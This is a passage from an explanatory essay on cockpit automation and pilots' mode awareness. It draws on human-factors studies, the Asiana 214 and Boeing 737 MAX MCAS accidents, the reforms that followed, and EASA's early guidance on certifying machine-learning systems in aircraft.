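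The FAA also wants crews to be able to compare commanded values with actual ones, so they can tell whether the system will do what they expect. For auto-descent, the most useful comparison would be between the aircraft's altitude and the planned path. A pilot who saw the aircraft getting further above the path would know to extend the speed brakes, even after missing the label change.

### Labels for modes

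On most modern airliners, the active modes appear as short labels along the top of the main flight display, in a strip that pilots call the flight mode annunciator. The labels distinguish an engaged mode, which is controlling the aircraft, from an armed mode, which takes over only when some condition is met. Without that distinction, a crew can mistake an armed mode for an engaged one. Feary gives the example of Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which a fighter shot down in 1983 after it strayed into Soviet airspace. The display for its inertial navigation mode looked the same whether the mode was armed or engaged.

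When a pilot selects a mode, the FAA wants the display to confirm it. Changes the crew did not command need an indication too, because people tend to assume that the last mode they selected is still active. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) describes FAA autopilot guidance that suggests boxing or flashing the label for about ten seconds when an armed mode engages.

A pilot can easily look elsewhere for ten seconds. Rosenkrans cites Boeing research in which pilots missed 30–40% of mode changes even though a green box appeared around each new label. He also quotes the captain of a Boeing 737 that flew through another aircraft's wake during a turn. The disturbance switched the autopilot out of the mode that followed the selected heading. Neither pilot noticed, and the aircraft was about 70 degrees off course when a controller corrected them.

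The FAA also wants the current mode to stay on display at all times, so a crew that misses the box can still read the label, but the crew needs a reason to look. Johnson and Pritchett, in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, tested this with an error similar to the one at Strasbourg. Twelve airline pilots flew simulated approaches using flight path angle mode, and on one approach an experimenter secretly triggered vertical speed mode instead. Ten failed to detect the steep descent before the aircraft was well below its path. Rosenkrans cites a summary, apparently of the same experiment, that gives the number as eleven and adds that the mode display was working normally.

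### What pilots look at

Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens wanted to know whether pilots miss mode changes because they don't look or because they don't understand what they see. In a study published in 2007, they tracked the eye movements of ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines. Each pilot flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, then took a test of their knowledge of the automation. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) set out the study's design before the results were available.

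The researchers planted problems for the pilots. Some were ordinary clearance changes that took the aircraft out of a mode the pilot would need again later. Others were false labels on the mode display, added to see whether anyone would react. The pilots checked basic flight information such as speed and altitude far more than they checked the mode labels. They often failed to verify modes they had selected themselves, and often missed automatic mode changes.

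The most informative problem involved two mode labels that differ by one short word. In "VNAV PTH", the 747 follows its planned vertical path and starts down at the calculated point, while in "VNAV ALT" it holds its altitude and flies past that point. The experimenters put the aircraft into VNAV ALT during the cruise. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that four of the 20 pilots made sure the aircraft was in the right mode before the descent was due. Nine of the other 16 looked at the VNAV ALT label but did nothing. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not explain why.

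A brighter or larger label would mainly have helped the seven pilots who did not look. The other nine needed to know what "VNAV ALT" meant for the next part of the flight. This result is more convincing than those from the false labels because the VNAV ALT label was correct and the aircraft did what it implied. A pilot who ignores a false label may be trusting the aircraft's actual behaviour.

Pilots' own accounts agree with the eye-tracking data. Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998), in *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, surveyed 203 pilots of the MD-11 airliner. Of these, 98% said they usually or always used the speed scale to see what speed the automation was commanding, but only 59% said they used the mode labels that often to follow its vertical guidance. Pilots have good reason to watch speed and altitude closely, since these determine whether the aircraft is safe, but pilots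 can detect a wrong mode from them only once the aircraft has started to do something wrong or has failed to do something it should have.

### Naming the behaviour

Many mode labels describe how the autopilot controls the aircraft, so the pilot has to work out what the aircraft will do. On the MD-11, "PITCH" means the aircraft controls its speed by raising or lowering its nose, and "IDLE" means the engines are at idle. Feary and colleagues found that this pair of labels stood for more than three different behaviours.

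Two of those behaviours can occur during a descent. If a controller keeps the aircraft high for too long, the aircraft speeds up to about ten knots below its limit to get back down to the planned path quickly. If the planned path is too steep, the aircraft holds a lower speed until the path flattens out, much as auto-descent does in a tailwind. The existing display showed "PITCH" and "IDLE" in both cases, and only the speed target differed. Feary and colleagues designed a display that showed "LATE DESCENT" in the first case and "DESCENT OVERSPEED" in the second.

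They tested it on 27 MD-11 pilots in three groups. The first group flew with the existing display and no extra training. The second used the existing display after a computer course of about two hours on how the automation chooses its vertical behaviour. The third took the same course and flew with the new display. The experimenters stopped the simulator at eight points on a flight from Portland to Seattle. At each stop, the pilots answered questions about the current and next situations and used paper slide rules to build the mode display they expected next.

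| Average score | Existing display | Existing display and training | New display and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the next mode display | 79% | 86% | 91% |
| Describing the present situation | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| Describing the next situation | 79% | 77% | 83% |

Training alone made no statistically reliable difference. The pilots with the new display did reliably better than the untrained group, although they had the least experience on the MD-11, averaging 604 hours against 1,672.

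But the group with the new display had an easier test. To build the next display, they had to choose one label for the aircraft's behaviour, while the other groups had to choose two technical ones. The question sheets also used the new display's names for behaviours, so the other groups had to translate. These advantages less easily explain why the group did better on questions about where the next altitude target would come from. They got 96% of these right, compared with 79% for the group with training alone and 64% for the untrained group.

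Stopping the simulator also gave everyone time to study the display. The experiment therefore tested whether plain labels help pilots who look at them, like the nine who read "VNAV ALT" and did nothing, but not whether busy pilots would notice when a label changed.

Airliners have hardly adopted such displays. Mumaw (2021), in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, writes that a handful of redesigns reduced pilots' confusion, yet the interfaces on the newest jets have changed little. He blames economics, because manufacturers want pilots qualified on one version of an aircraft to be able to fly the next with little retraining, and a new interface also raises training costs and the risk of certification delays. His "plan B" leaves the existing interface alone and adds a small "interpreter" display that shows in simple graphics what the automation is doing and what it will do next. Etherington,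 Kramer and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of onboard system state and path awareness technologies during transport operations*, used a NASA simulator to evaluate a related display called "Automation Does What?" against a flight deck modelled on the Boeing 787.

An extra display is easier to sell, but it gives a crew one more place to look. The pilots in the 747 study who misread a label would have to look at the new display for it to help them.

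### Checking a command before it takes effect

The FAA also wants crews to be able to review complicated commands before activating them. For example, a flight management system can show a changed route as a temporary plan and wait for the pilot to accept it. This guards against typing errors and against the mistaken assumption that the system has changed only what the pilot asked it to change.

One problem in the 747 study shows why this belief is risky. The pilots received a new departure runway and entered it in the flight management system. The system deleted the take-off speeds, left a gap in the route, and changed an altitude restriction from "at 9,000 feet" to "at or above 9,000 feet". A pilot who glanced at the new route on the map could easily miss the changed restriction, because the line on the map would look the same.

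A preview can therefore fail if it shows the whole plan without marking what has changed. It can also fail because someone who has accepted hundreds of correct plans in a row may accept the next one out of habit, without reading it.

### Warnings before the limit

An autopilot can hide a growing problem by compensating for it. If ice builds up on one wing, the autopilot holds the wings level with a steady correction, and the flight looks normal. When it runs out of control authority, it disconnects, and the pilot suddenly has to control an aircraft that tends to roll. The FAA therefore requires an automated system to inform the crew when it is near its operating limit, behaving abnormally, or unable to do what they selected. According to Rosenkrans, some specialists call an early alert "bark before bite", and it gives the pilot time to take the controls before the autopilot disconnects.

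An Aeromexico DC-10 stalled over Luxembourg in 1979 while its autopilot was trying to hold a climb rate that the engines could not sustain. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot kept raising the nose to maintain the climb. The autopilot was doing what its mode required, so a correct mode label would not have been enough. The crew also needed to know that the aircraft could not sustain the climb.

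Early alerts work only when trouble builds up gradually. On Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, a sensor malfunction made the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnect without any build-up. *'Automation addiction,' other airline flight issues could be mitigated* (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, 2013), a summary of work by Eric Geiselman and colleagues, describes the disconnection as catching the pilots off guard and starting a series of critical errors.

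Other alerts respond to the result of an error, whatever caused it. Rosenkrans quotes a DC-9 captain whose first officer knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold while cleaning its panel with a wet wipe. Light turbulence masked the slow climb that followed. An altitude alert went off 250 feet above the assigned level, and the crew descended. Terrain warnings work the same way. Such alerts can catch mistakes that no designer thought of, but only late, and they don't identify the mistake.

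If a pilot accidentally switches off a hydraulic pump, the resulting alert may look just like the one for a broken pump, which can send the crew looking for the wrong cause. The FAA accepts this kind of alert if other information, such as the checklist for the failure, leads the crew to the real cause. A crew may also fail to take in an alert at all. Mumaw and Billman describe accidents in which disoriented pilots kept pushing the nose down while a voice alert repeated "terrain", in some cases for as long as ten seconds.

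### Taking over

A crew that understands the problem still needs a way to act on it. The FAA wants controls that let the crew prepare the next task without disturbing the present one, see clearly what they are controlling, and step in manually or return to manual flight. These requirements are meant to keep pilots from wrongly assuming that an input affected only what they intended. The MD-88 captain made this mistake when he turned the vertical speed wheel.

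Disconnecting the autopilot avoids many of these conditions because the pilot no longer has to know how each mode will respond. But some pilots push on the controls without disconnecting it first, and the A300 that crashed at Nagoya had no protection against the hazards this can create. The rule on autopilots has addressed this problem since 2006. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the system must not create a potential hazard or an unsafe loss of speed when a pilot tries to override it.

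Pilots can also work against each other. On Air France 447, both pilots could make inputs at the same time, and neither could easily see what the other was doing. Geiselman and colleagues found that simultaneous inputs cancelled out the copilot's attempted corrections. They designed a prototype display that shows both pilots' inputs and the aircraft's response.

### Bainbridge's objection

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned whether people can supervise automation well. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both. Operators lose skills they no longer practise, and they cannot watch attentively for long when almost nothing happens. A more reliable system gives them less practice and less reason to expect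 trouble. When they do have to take over, the situation is likely to be unusual and therefore harder than the work they used to do.

The evidence on attention largely supports her. Mumaw and Billman cite research in which performance declined after as little as 15 minutes of continuous monitoring. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an experiment by Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler, who had 18 experienced pilots fly an arrival into New York in a 747-400 simulator and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about. About a fifth of their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight when everything was going to plan, and a much smaller share did when things were going badly. Higher automation also helped pilots spend more of their time thinking ahead.

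A second pilot provides less protection than one might hope. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of both pilots in 17 Boeing 737 crews. With the autopilot on, the pilot flying looked less at the main attitude display and more at the navigation display. The monitoring pilot's attention shifted the same way, although it would have been more useful for one of them to keep watching the attitude display. Jarvis suggests that some accidents attributed to "insufficient" monitoring may have involved two pilots watching the same thing.

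The evidence on skill is more mixed. In a 2014 study by Casner, Schooler and two colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Bainbridge's argument therefore seems to apply more to reasoning than to handling the controls. This poses a difficulty for the rule on crews and equipment, because a crew has to reason about the aircraft's state before it can intervene appropriately.

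### Fewer modes and more practice

Better displays cannot fully solve the problem Bainbridge raised, since crews still have to pay attention to them. But designers can give crews more to do in normal flight and make unusual situations resemble normal ones. Rosenkrans describes a Boeing team's attempt to do this in a proposal for a new autopilot interface. A typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, direction and vertical movement. The proposal had seven, with plain labels such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN", and crews would use the same seven for cruising, approaching, landing and going around.

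This helps with practice as well as memory. On an existing aircraft, a pilot may go months without using the modes for a go-around, in which the crew abandons a landing and climbs away. In the Boeing design, pilots would use the same controls and labels in every ordinary climb. The team also tried to make each automated way of flying match how a pilot would fly by hand, so that using the automation would keep some of that reasoning familiar. Pilots would still need simulator training to practise handling failures.

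Small, regular tasks can also keep crews involved. For example, the Flight Safety Foundation recommends that pilots call out every mode change. Mumaw and Billman point out that pilots seem able to suppress mind-wandering when they expect a short, important period of monitoring. A display that shows when the next mode change is due could help them choose when to monitor closely, but it would not help with unexpected changes.

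A designer who doubts that crews will pay attention may prefer protections that stop errors automatically. The FAA warns against using too many of them against a single error. They can prevent a crew from using its judgement in a situation the designer did not foresee, and if they become a nuisance, crews may find ways around them. Early ground proximity warning systems gave so many false alarms that some pilots switched them off.

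Auto-descent could have the same problem. Suppose it rejects any altitude below the published safe minimum for the area, one of the protections suggested earlier against a wrong setting. In some places, controllers with radar can safely clear an aircraft below that minimum, so the system would sometimes reject a correct instruction. Pilots who fly there every day would soon learn to switch auto-descent off before the controller called, and they would then have no protection against a wrong setting.

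## Two accidents that tested the approach: Asiana 214 and the 737 MAX

On 6 July 2013, four days after § 25.1302 took effect in the United States, a Boeing 777 flown by the Korean airline Asiana hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The weather was good, and the automation worked as Boeing had designed it. The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers to hold a selected speed, was controlling his airspeed, but it had stopped doing so. The 777 dates from the 1990s, so the new rule did not apply to it. The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents happened after the FAA had listed the rule among the requirements for that aircraft.

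### How the autothrottle stopped controlling speed

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the sequence of events in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). A controller asked the crew to keep 180 knots until they were five miles from the runway. The crew agreed, managed the descent badly, and reached that point well above the normal path.

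To descend faster, the pilot flying selected "flight level change", a mode in which the aircraft climbs or descends to the altitude set in the autopilot's window. William Bramble, an NTSB investigator quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, said the pilot had apparently forgotten that, less than a minute earlier, he had set that altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was already below 3,000 feet, so it began to climb.

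| What the crew did | What the automation did |
|---|---|
| Selected flight level change with 3,000 feet in the window | Started a climb |
| Disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle | The autothrottle changed to a mode called HOLD and left the levers at idle |
| Switched off one flight director while the other was on | The autothrottle stayed in HOLD |

In a flight level change descent, the autothrottle leaves the engines at idle and the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. If the pilot moves the thrust levers, HOLD keeps the autothrottle from moving them back, which is sensible because the pilot doesn't want to push against a motor. But the Asiana pilot had also disconnected the autopilot and was using the nose to get back to the correct path. He didn't know that he alone was now controlling the speed.

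The crew could also have restored automatic speed control by switching off both flight directors, which draw guidance bars on the pilots' displays. With both off at the same time, the autothrottle would have returned to its speed mode and held 137 knots, the correct approach speed. Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of switching both off and then turning one back on, but this crew never had both off together. According to the NTSB's slides on the accident, Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention that switching both off would reset the autothrottle.

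At 500 feet, the engines were still at idle and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of 700. The airspeed had only just fallen to 137 knots, so the speed display would have looked normal at a glance. The crew noticed the low speed at about 200 feet and began a go-around below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away.

### Documented but not understood

The pilot flying told investigators that he thought the autothrottle was "always working" (Jacobsen, *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing*). Bramble identified two mistaken beliefs behind this. The pilot expected the autothrottle to resume controlling speed after he had moved the levers. He also relied on the feature pilots call "wake-up", which engages the autothrottle automatically if the speed gets too low but does not work in HOLD. The instructor beside him, an experienced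 777 captain, also thought the autothrottle was set for 137 knots (MPR News, *NTSB: Flight attendants ejected during crash*, 2013).

FlightGlobal reported that investigators found the same misunderstanding among other pilots of the 777 and among pilots of the 787, which has similar controls. An FAA official told the NTSB's hearing that the autothrottle had gone into HOLD after a traffic-avoidance manoeuvre on a 787 test flight. The FAA's test pilot let the speed decay to see what would happen, expecting the autothrottle to resume control of the speed, and eventually had to add thrust himself. Lowy and Mendoza (2014) reported that American and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem before the accident. Since a certification pilot made the same mistake, the Asiana pilot's inexperience on the 777 is only a partial explanation.

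Boeing had documented part of the behaviour. In *FLCH*, forum user maui (2019) quotes a note from the NTSB's full report that lists flight level change among the conditions in which the autothrottle will not activate by itself. AOPA reported that Robert Sumwalt, then an NTSB board member, thought that the pilot could have understood the system "if you piece it all together", but that the documents did not present it clearly.

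Boeing replied that the crew had "numerous cues", both visual and tactile, according to AIN (2014). This is a strong argument about the crew's performance, because the NTSB's probable cause included their mismanagement of the descent and inadequate monitoring of airspeed, and a pilot who watches the speed does not need to know about HOLD. It is a weaker defence of the design, because people check a quantity less often when they believe a machine is controlling it. The low-speed alert did not make up for this, since Boeing had designed it for cruise, where a crew has more height to recover.

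The NTSB named the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot as a contributing factor, along with Boeing's inadequate description of them and Asiana's training. It thought both a simpler design and better training could reduce such errors. In its letter to the FAA, the NTSB (2014) asked for better 777 training and documentation on the autothrottle's modes and the logic of its automatic activation.

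That request adds some of the functional logic to what a crew must know. The pilot's mental model had one state, "autothrottle on", where the machine had two. The autothrottle adds thrust when airspeed falls in speed mode, but not in HOLD. Under Heymann and Degani's test, those states could not share a name if the crew's task includes knowing whether anything is protecting their speed. The conditions for entering and leaving HOLD are part of the system's behaviour, whereas the software that implements it is mechanism.

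### What MCAS did

Boeing had removed the description of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) from the draft 737 MAX crew manual, so pilots could not piece together how it worked from notes in the manual. MCAS was involved in the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, which killed all 346 people on board. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes MCAS and both flights.

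The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. They tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Its setting, or trim, determines how hard a pilot must push or pull on the control column to keep the aircraft level. MCAS moved it nose-down under three conditions:

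- The autopilot was off.
- The flaps were fully retracted.
- The angle of attack, as measured by one sensor, was above a threshold.

The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS did not compare their readings, so one faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

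Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests it extended the function to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further for the same effect, so the maximum movement per activation rose from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA asked an international team to review its certification of the MAX's flight controls, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) traces this change through the software requirements. Revision C covered only high speeds, Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing's safety assessment stopped at Revision C, and the team found no documented safety analysis after that. Boeing told the NTSB, however, that pilots had re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator and kept the same severity rating.

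A separate Boeing analysis covered the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor together with a false reading from the other. Boeing already rated this combination catastrophic, so it saw no need to update the analysis when it added MCAS. The analysis therefore left out the failure of a single sensor, a less severe fault that MCAS had made far more dangerous.

### Out of the manual

The draft crew manual described MCAS until early 2016, when Boeing removed the description around the time of Revision D. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no formal process to make sure that all the relevant specialists agreed. In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot emailed the FAA to ask it to accept the removal, arguing that MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and operated far outside normal flight. He used "transparent" to mean invisible, as the FAA's guidance does.

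Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep the differences from the previous 737 small, because airlines wanted to move their pilots to the MAX without simulator training. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training-requirements group about MCAS. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

The manual omitted MCAS, and the FAA's Flight Standardization Board did not fully know what the system did, so the board could not judge what training pilots needed.

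### Listed in the certification basis

Boeing applied to certify the MAX on 30 June 2012, a year before § 25.1302 took effect. The FAA (2016) explained in the Federal Register that a changed aircraft must meet the rules in force on the date of application, with exceptions that allow earlier versions of those rules. The application date alone therefore did not make § 25.1302 part of the MAX's certification basis, the list of rules that an aircraft has to meet.

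The Joint Authorities Technical Review found § 25.1302 in the MAX's type certificate data sheet with no exception noted, while about 40 other rules had exceptions. Boeing had chosen to comply with some rules that came into force after its application, and this was presumably one of them. The rule formally applied to the whole aircraft, but Boeing and the FAA applied it only in part. Boeing did not identify MCAS as needing to comply, and nobody assessed the system under the rule or designed human factors tests for it.

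The process for certifying changed aircraft made this easier to miss because it covers only changes and the areas they affect. The angle-of-attack sensors fell outside it because they were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, even though they affected MCAS. The team wanted the process to also cover unchanged parts that affect a changed system.

The FAA also had too few people who could have noticed. Its Boeing oversight office had 24 engineers, while about 1,500 people at Boeing worked on certification under authority the FAA had delegated to the company. The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, then delegated those too. The information it received about MCAS was spread across many documents and went to separate groups. The team believed that closer FAA involvement would likely have led to a safer design.

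### The pilot Boeing assumed

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". According to the NTSB, Boeing based this rating on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise the activation and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing also assumed that they would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure. It used these assumptions on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

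The assessment also relied on an assumption about how quickly pilots would respond. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move little more than one degree in four seconds, which Boeing considered manageable. A full activation lasted about ten seconds. Boeing also reasoned that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the pilot would restore the trim after each.

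The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the guidance on response times. The three-second figure goes back decades, to a time when crews watched their autopilots more closely. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer to respond than the guidance allows, even to abnormal events they expected. Yet manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

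Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator. It moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause this movement in service, so the pilots received none of the other warnings that such a reading produces.

### The case for leaving it out

The strongest version of Boeing's reasoning follows the FAA's distinction between behaviour and functional logic. MCAS had no button or display, and was meant to act only in conditions that airline pilots rarely enter. It worked in the background, like the automatic systems that the FAA excludes from paragraph (c). If MCAS misfired, the crew would see the stabiliser moving without their command, just as they would after an electrical fault. They could then follow the existing "runaway stabiliser" procedure,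 which is to hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle, move two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, and trim by hand with a wheel. The same steps work whatever is driving the stabiliser, so knowing the cause would not change what the crew should do.

The aircraft's flight the day before the Lion Air accident supports this argument. A different crew faced the same false reading and, after several nose-down movements, noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain moved the switches to cutout, then to normal, and back to cutout when the problem returned. The crew, who had not heard of MCAS, trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

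They still had to work out that the problem was with the trim. After landing, the captain told an engineer that the two pilots' displays had disagreed on airspeed and altitude, and that a warning light had come on for the system that adjusts the feel of the control column. According to the NTSB's summary, he did not mention the automatic trimming. The next crew to fly the aircraft had to diagnose the same problem.

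### Why the procedure was hard to recognise

A procedure can help only if the crew recognises the situation it is for. Boeing expected continuous nose-down movement to lead crews to the runaway procedure, but the accident crews saw something else:

| What Boeing assumed | What the crews experienced |
|---|---|
| The movement itself would draw attention to the stabiliser | A stall warning was already shaking the captain's column, and the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed |
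| The movement would be continuous | It lasted up to ten seconds at a time, and stopped when the pilot used the trim switches |
| The pilot would fully correct each movement | The Ethiopian captain only partly corrected the first, and the Lion Air crew did not fully correct the last few |

The pauses were especially misleading. After a pilot trimmed the nose up, MCAS waited five seconds before its next command. The stabiliser stopped moving during that time, which gave the pilot reason to think the problem was over. The crew had no indication of whether a stationary stabiliser meant that the problem was over or that MCAS was waiting.

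Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS either, although it interrupts nose-down electric trim on previous 737s. Boeing disabled this protection for MCAS because MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back. A pilot with years on the older model could reasonably conclude that trim movement that continued despite a firm pull was not a normal trim fault.

The Lion Air crew came close to a solution by chance. After the second nose-down movement, they extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. They then retracted the flaps, and MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in the next six minutes. Knowing that MCAS works only with the flaps up would have given them a strong reason to leave the flaps down.

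Pilots had received more information by the time of the Ethiopian accident. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual describing repeated nose-down trim caused by a false angle-of-attack reading. It told crews to follow the runaway procedure and leave the stabiliser trim switches in cutout. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them after MCAS activated a second time. But the stabiliser was still too far nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, they seem to have turned the electric trim back on. They trimmed only briefly, and MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

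The crew departed from the procedure, but the procedure had a weakness. The Joint Authorities Technical Review pointed out that the manual trim wheel becomes harder to turn as speed and trim error increase. Crews therefore needed to correct the trim electrically before using the cutout switches. The Boeing engineering simulator that the team tried did not reproduce the forces on the wheel. The case for leaving out MCAS also fails because even a crew that recognised the problem could not intervene as paragraph (c) requires without knowing how far MCAS could move the stabiliser and in what order to act.

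### Reforms after the accidents

In September 2019, the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess the MAX, and to make other manufacturers check every assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly to an uncommanded movement of the controls. It also asked the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem, develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and add those methods to its certification guidance. Finally, the NTSB wanted aircraft to have tools that identify the most urgent action when many alerts occur together.

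The redesign dealt with the sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of stabiliser movement, which the FAA (2022) lists as separate safety issues. MCAS now compares both sensors and activates only once for each high-angle event. It can no longer move the stabiliser too far for a pilot to control the aircraft with the column. The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020 and required simulator training for MAX pilots, and the manuals now describe MCAS. This time, the key certification activities included compliance reports for § 25.1302 (FAA, 2021). EASA carried out its own review, which it widened from MCAS to the whole flight control system and its interface with the pilot.

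In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls or change the aircraft's path or speed without a pilot's command. The FAA must ensure that manuals describe such systems and what to do if they operate incorrectly. It must also check the human-factors assumptions behind certain critical decisions before delegating those decisions to a manufacturer. The Act called for safety assessments of significant design changes to use realistic pilot response times. In August 2024, the FAA published a broader revision of its rules on system safety assessments, which an advisory group had recommended more than 20 years earlier.

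Guidance on § 25.1302 has changed less, and the FAA's 2013 circular was still active in August 2026. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had asked the FAA to clarify how the circular applies to changed aircraft, and to ensure that applicants assess failures of connected systems under realistic operating conditions. The four certification authorities' joint paper and GAMA have provided more detailed advice. Both documents help careful applicants, but GAMA's advice is voluntary, and an applicant who never identifies a function as relevant to the crew may not apply either document to it.

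The Act makes such an omission less likely because its test is what a system can do to the aircraft, not how often a pilot uses it. Under that test, MCAS would have belonged in the manual from the start, although its software code would not. The Asiana accident would have been harder to prevent this way. The 777 manual already had a note about the autothrottle, and adding the missing facts would have given pilots another exception to remember. Designing the autothrottle to protect against low speed even in HOLD would have removed the exception and made the pilot's simple belief true.

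## What changes when the system learns from data

Boeing's engineers could have listed every condition that put the 777's autothrottle into HOLD, even though the manuals left some of them out. For most machine-learning systems, nobody can write such a list. Engineers choose a general form of program, usually a neural network, and a large set of examples. A training procedure then adjusts thousands or millions of numbers inside the network, called weights, until its outputs match the examples closely enough. The network may work very well, but no engineer chose the rules it follows, and reading the weights does not reveal them.

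EASA's fullest answer to this problem is Issue 2 of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024. EASA still holds that a crew need not know a system's internals, but it no longer assumes that the crew can learn the system's behaviour in advance. For many systems, it therefore also wants the equipment to explain its results.

### An adviser with no modes

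Suppose a manufacturer wants to offer a diversion adviser, a tool that ranks the airports where an aircraft could land if a passenger falls ill or a system fails. A conventional version might discard airports with short runways, then those with bad weather, and sort the rest by flying time. A crew could learn these rules in a minute and predict the ranking fairly well.

The manufacturer instead trains a neural network on 200,000 past and simulated diversions. The network takes in 30 inputs, including fuel, wind, runway length and the nearest hospital. It may give better advice than the conventional version because it can balance these inputs in ways that are hard to write as rules. But suppose one airport was closed at night for most of the years the records cover, so few crews diverted there. The network may rank that airport low even at noon, and a pilot could not tell why from the airport's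 present condition. The network may also do badly when a wet runway, a strong crosswind and a hydraulic failure occur together, if each was common in the examples but the combination was rare.

Heymann and Degani's method for finding the smallest adequate picture is little help here. An analyst could treat every combination of inputs as a separate state, but the picture will be small only if large groups of states lead to the same result and a person can recognise each group. "Runway too short" describes such a group in the conventional adviser, but the combinations that lead the network to a bad ranking may have nothing in common that anyone can put into words.

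Engineers who follow DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, trace every part of the code back to a requirement. For machine learning, "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic", according to a report for EASA quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026). That paper also treats a trained network as breaking the assumption that the same input always gives the same output. But the assumption usually holds if the weights no longer change, so given the same input, the adviser will rank the same airports in the same order every time. A crew may still find the adviser unpredictable, as the rote group found Kieras and Bovair's panel.

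More testing helps only up to a point. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) objects that no finite set of tests can certify a network across its whole range of inputs, which may be large. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes EASA's suggestion to divide the range into small boxes and check the data and the network's stability in each. If the manufacturer divided only ten of the adviser's 30 quantities into ten bands each, there would be ten billion boxes, and a million test cases would leave at least 99.99% of them empty. Many boxes would describe impossible conditions, and a good result in one box is some evidence about its neighbours, but only if the network behaves similarly across them, which the manufacturer still has to show.

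Formal proof can cover every input for some networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes how researchers used a program called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. If the manufacturer proved in this way that the adviser never ranks an airport first if its runway is too short, pilots could rely on that rule without understanding anything else about the network. A conventional check that removes such airports from the list would do the same job with less work, but either method would prevent only this one kind of mistake.

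### A declared domain instead of a list

EASA wants manufacturers to provide "learning assurance", evidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the system performs well enough on new cases. Much of this evidence concerns the data. The manufacturer of the adviser would have to show, for example, that the 200,000 diversions are representative of the flights on which airlines will use the adviser.

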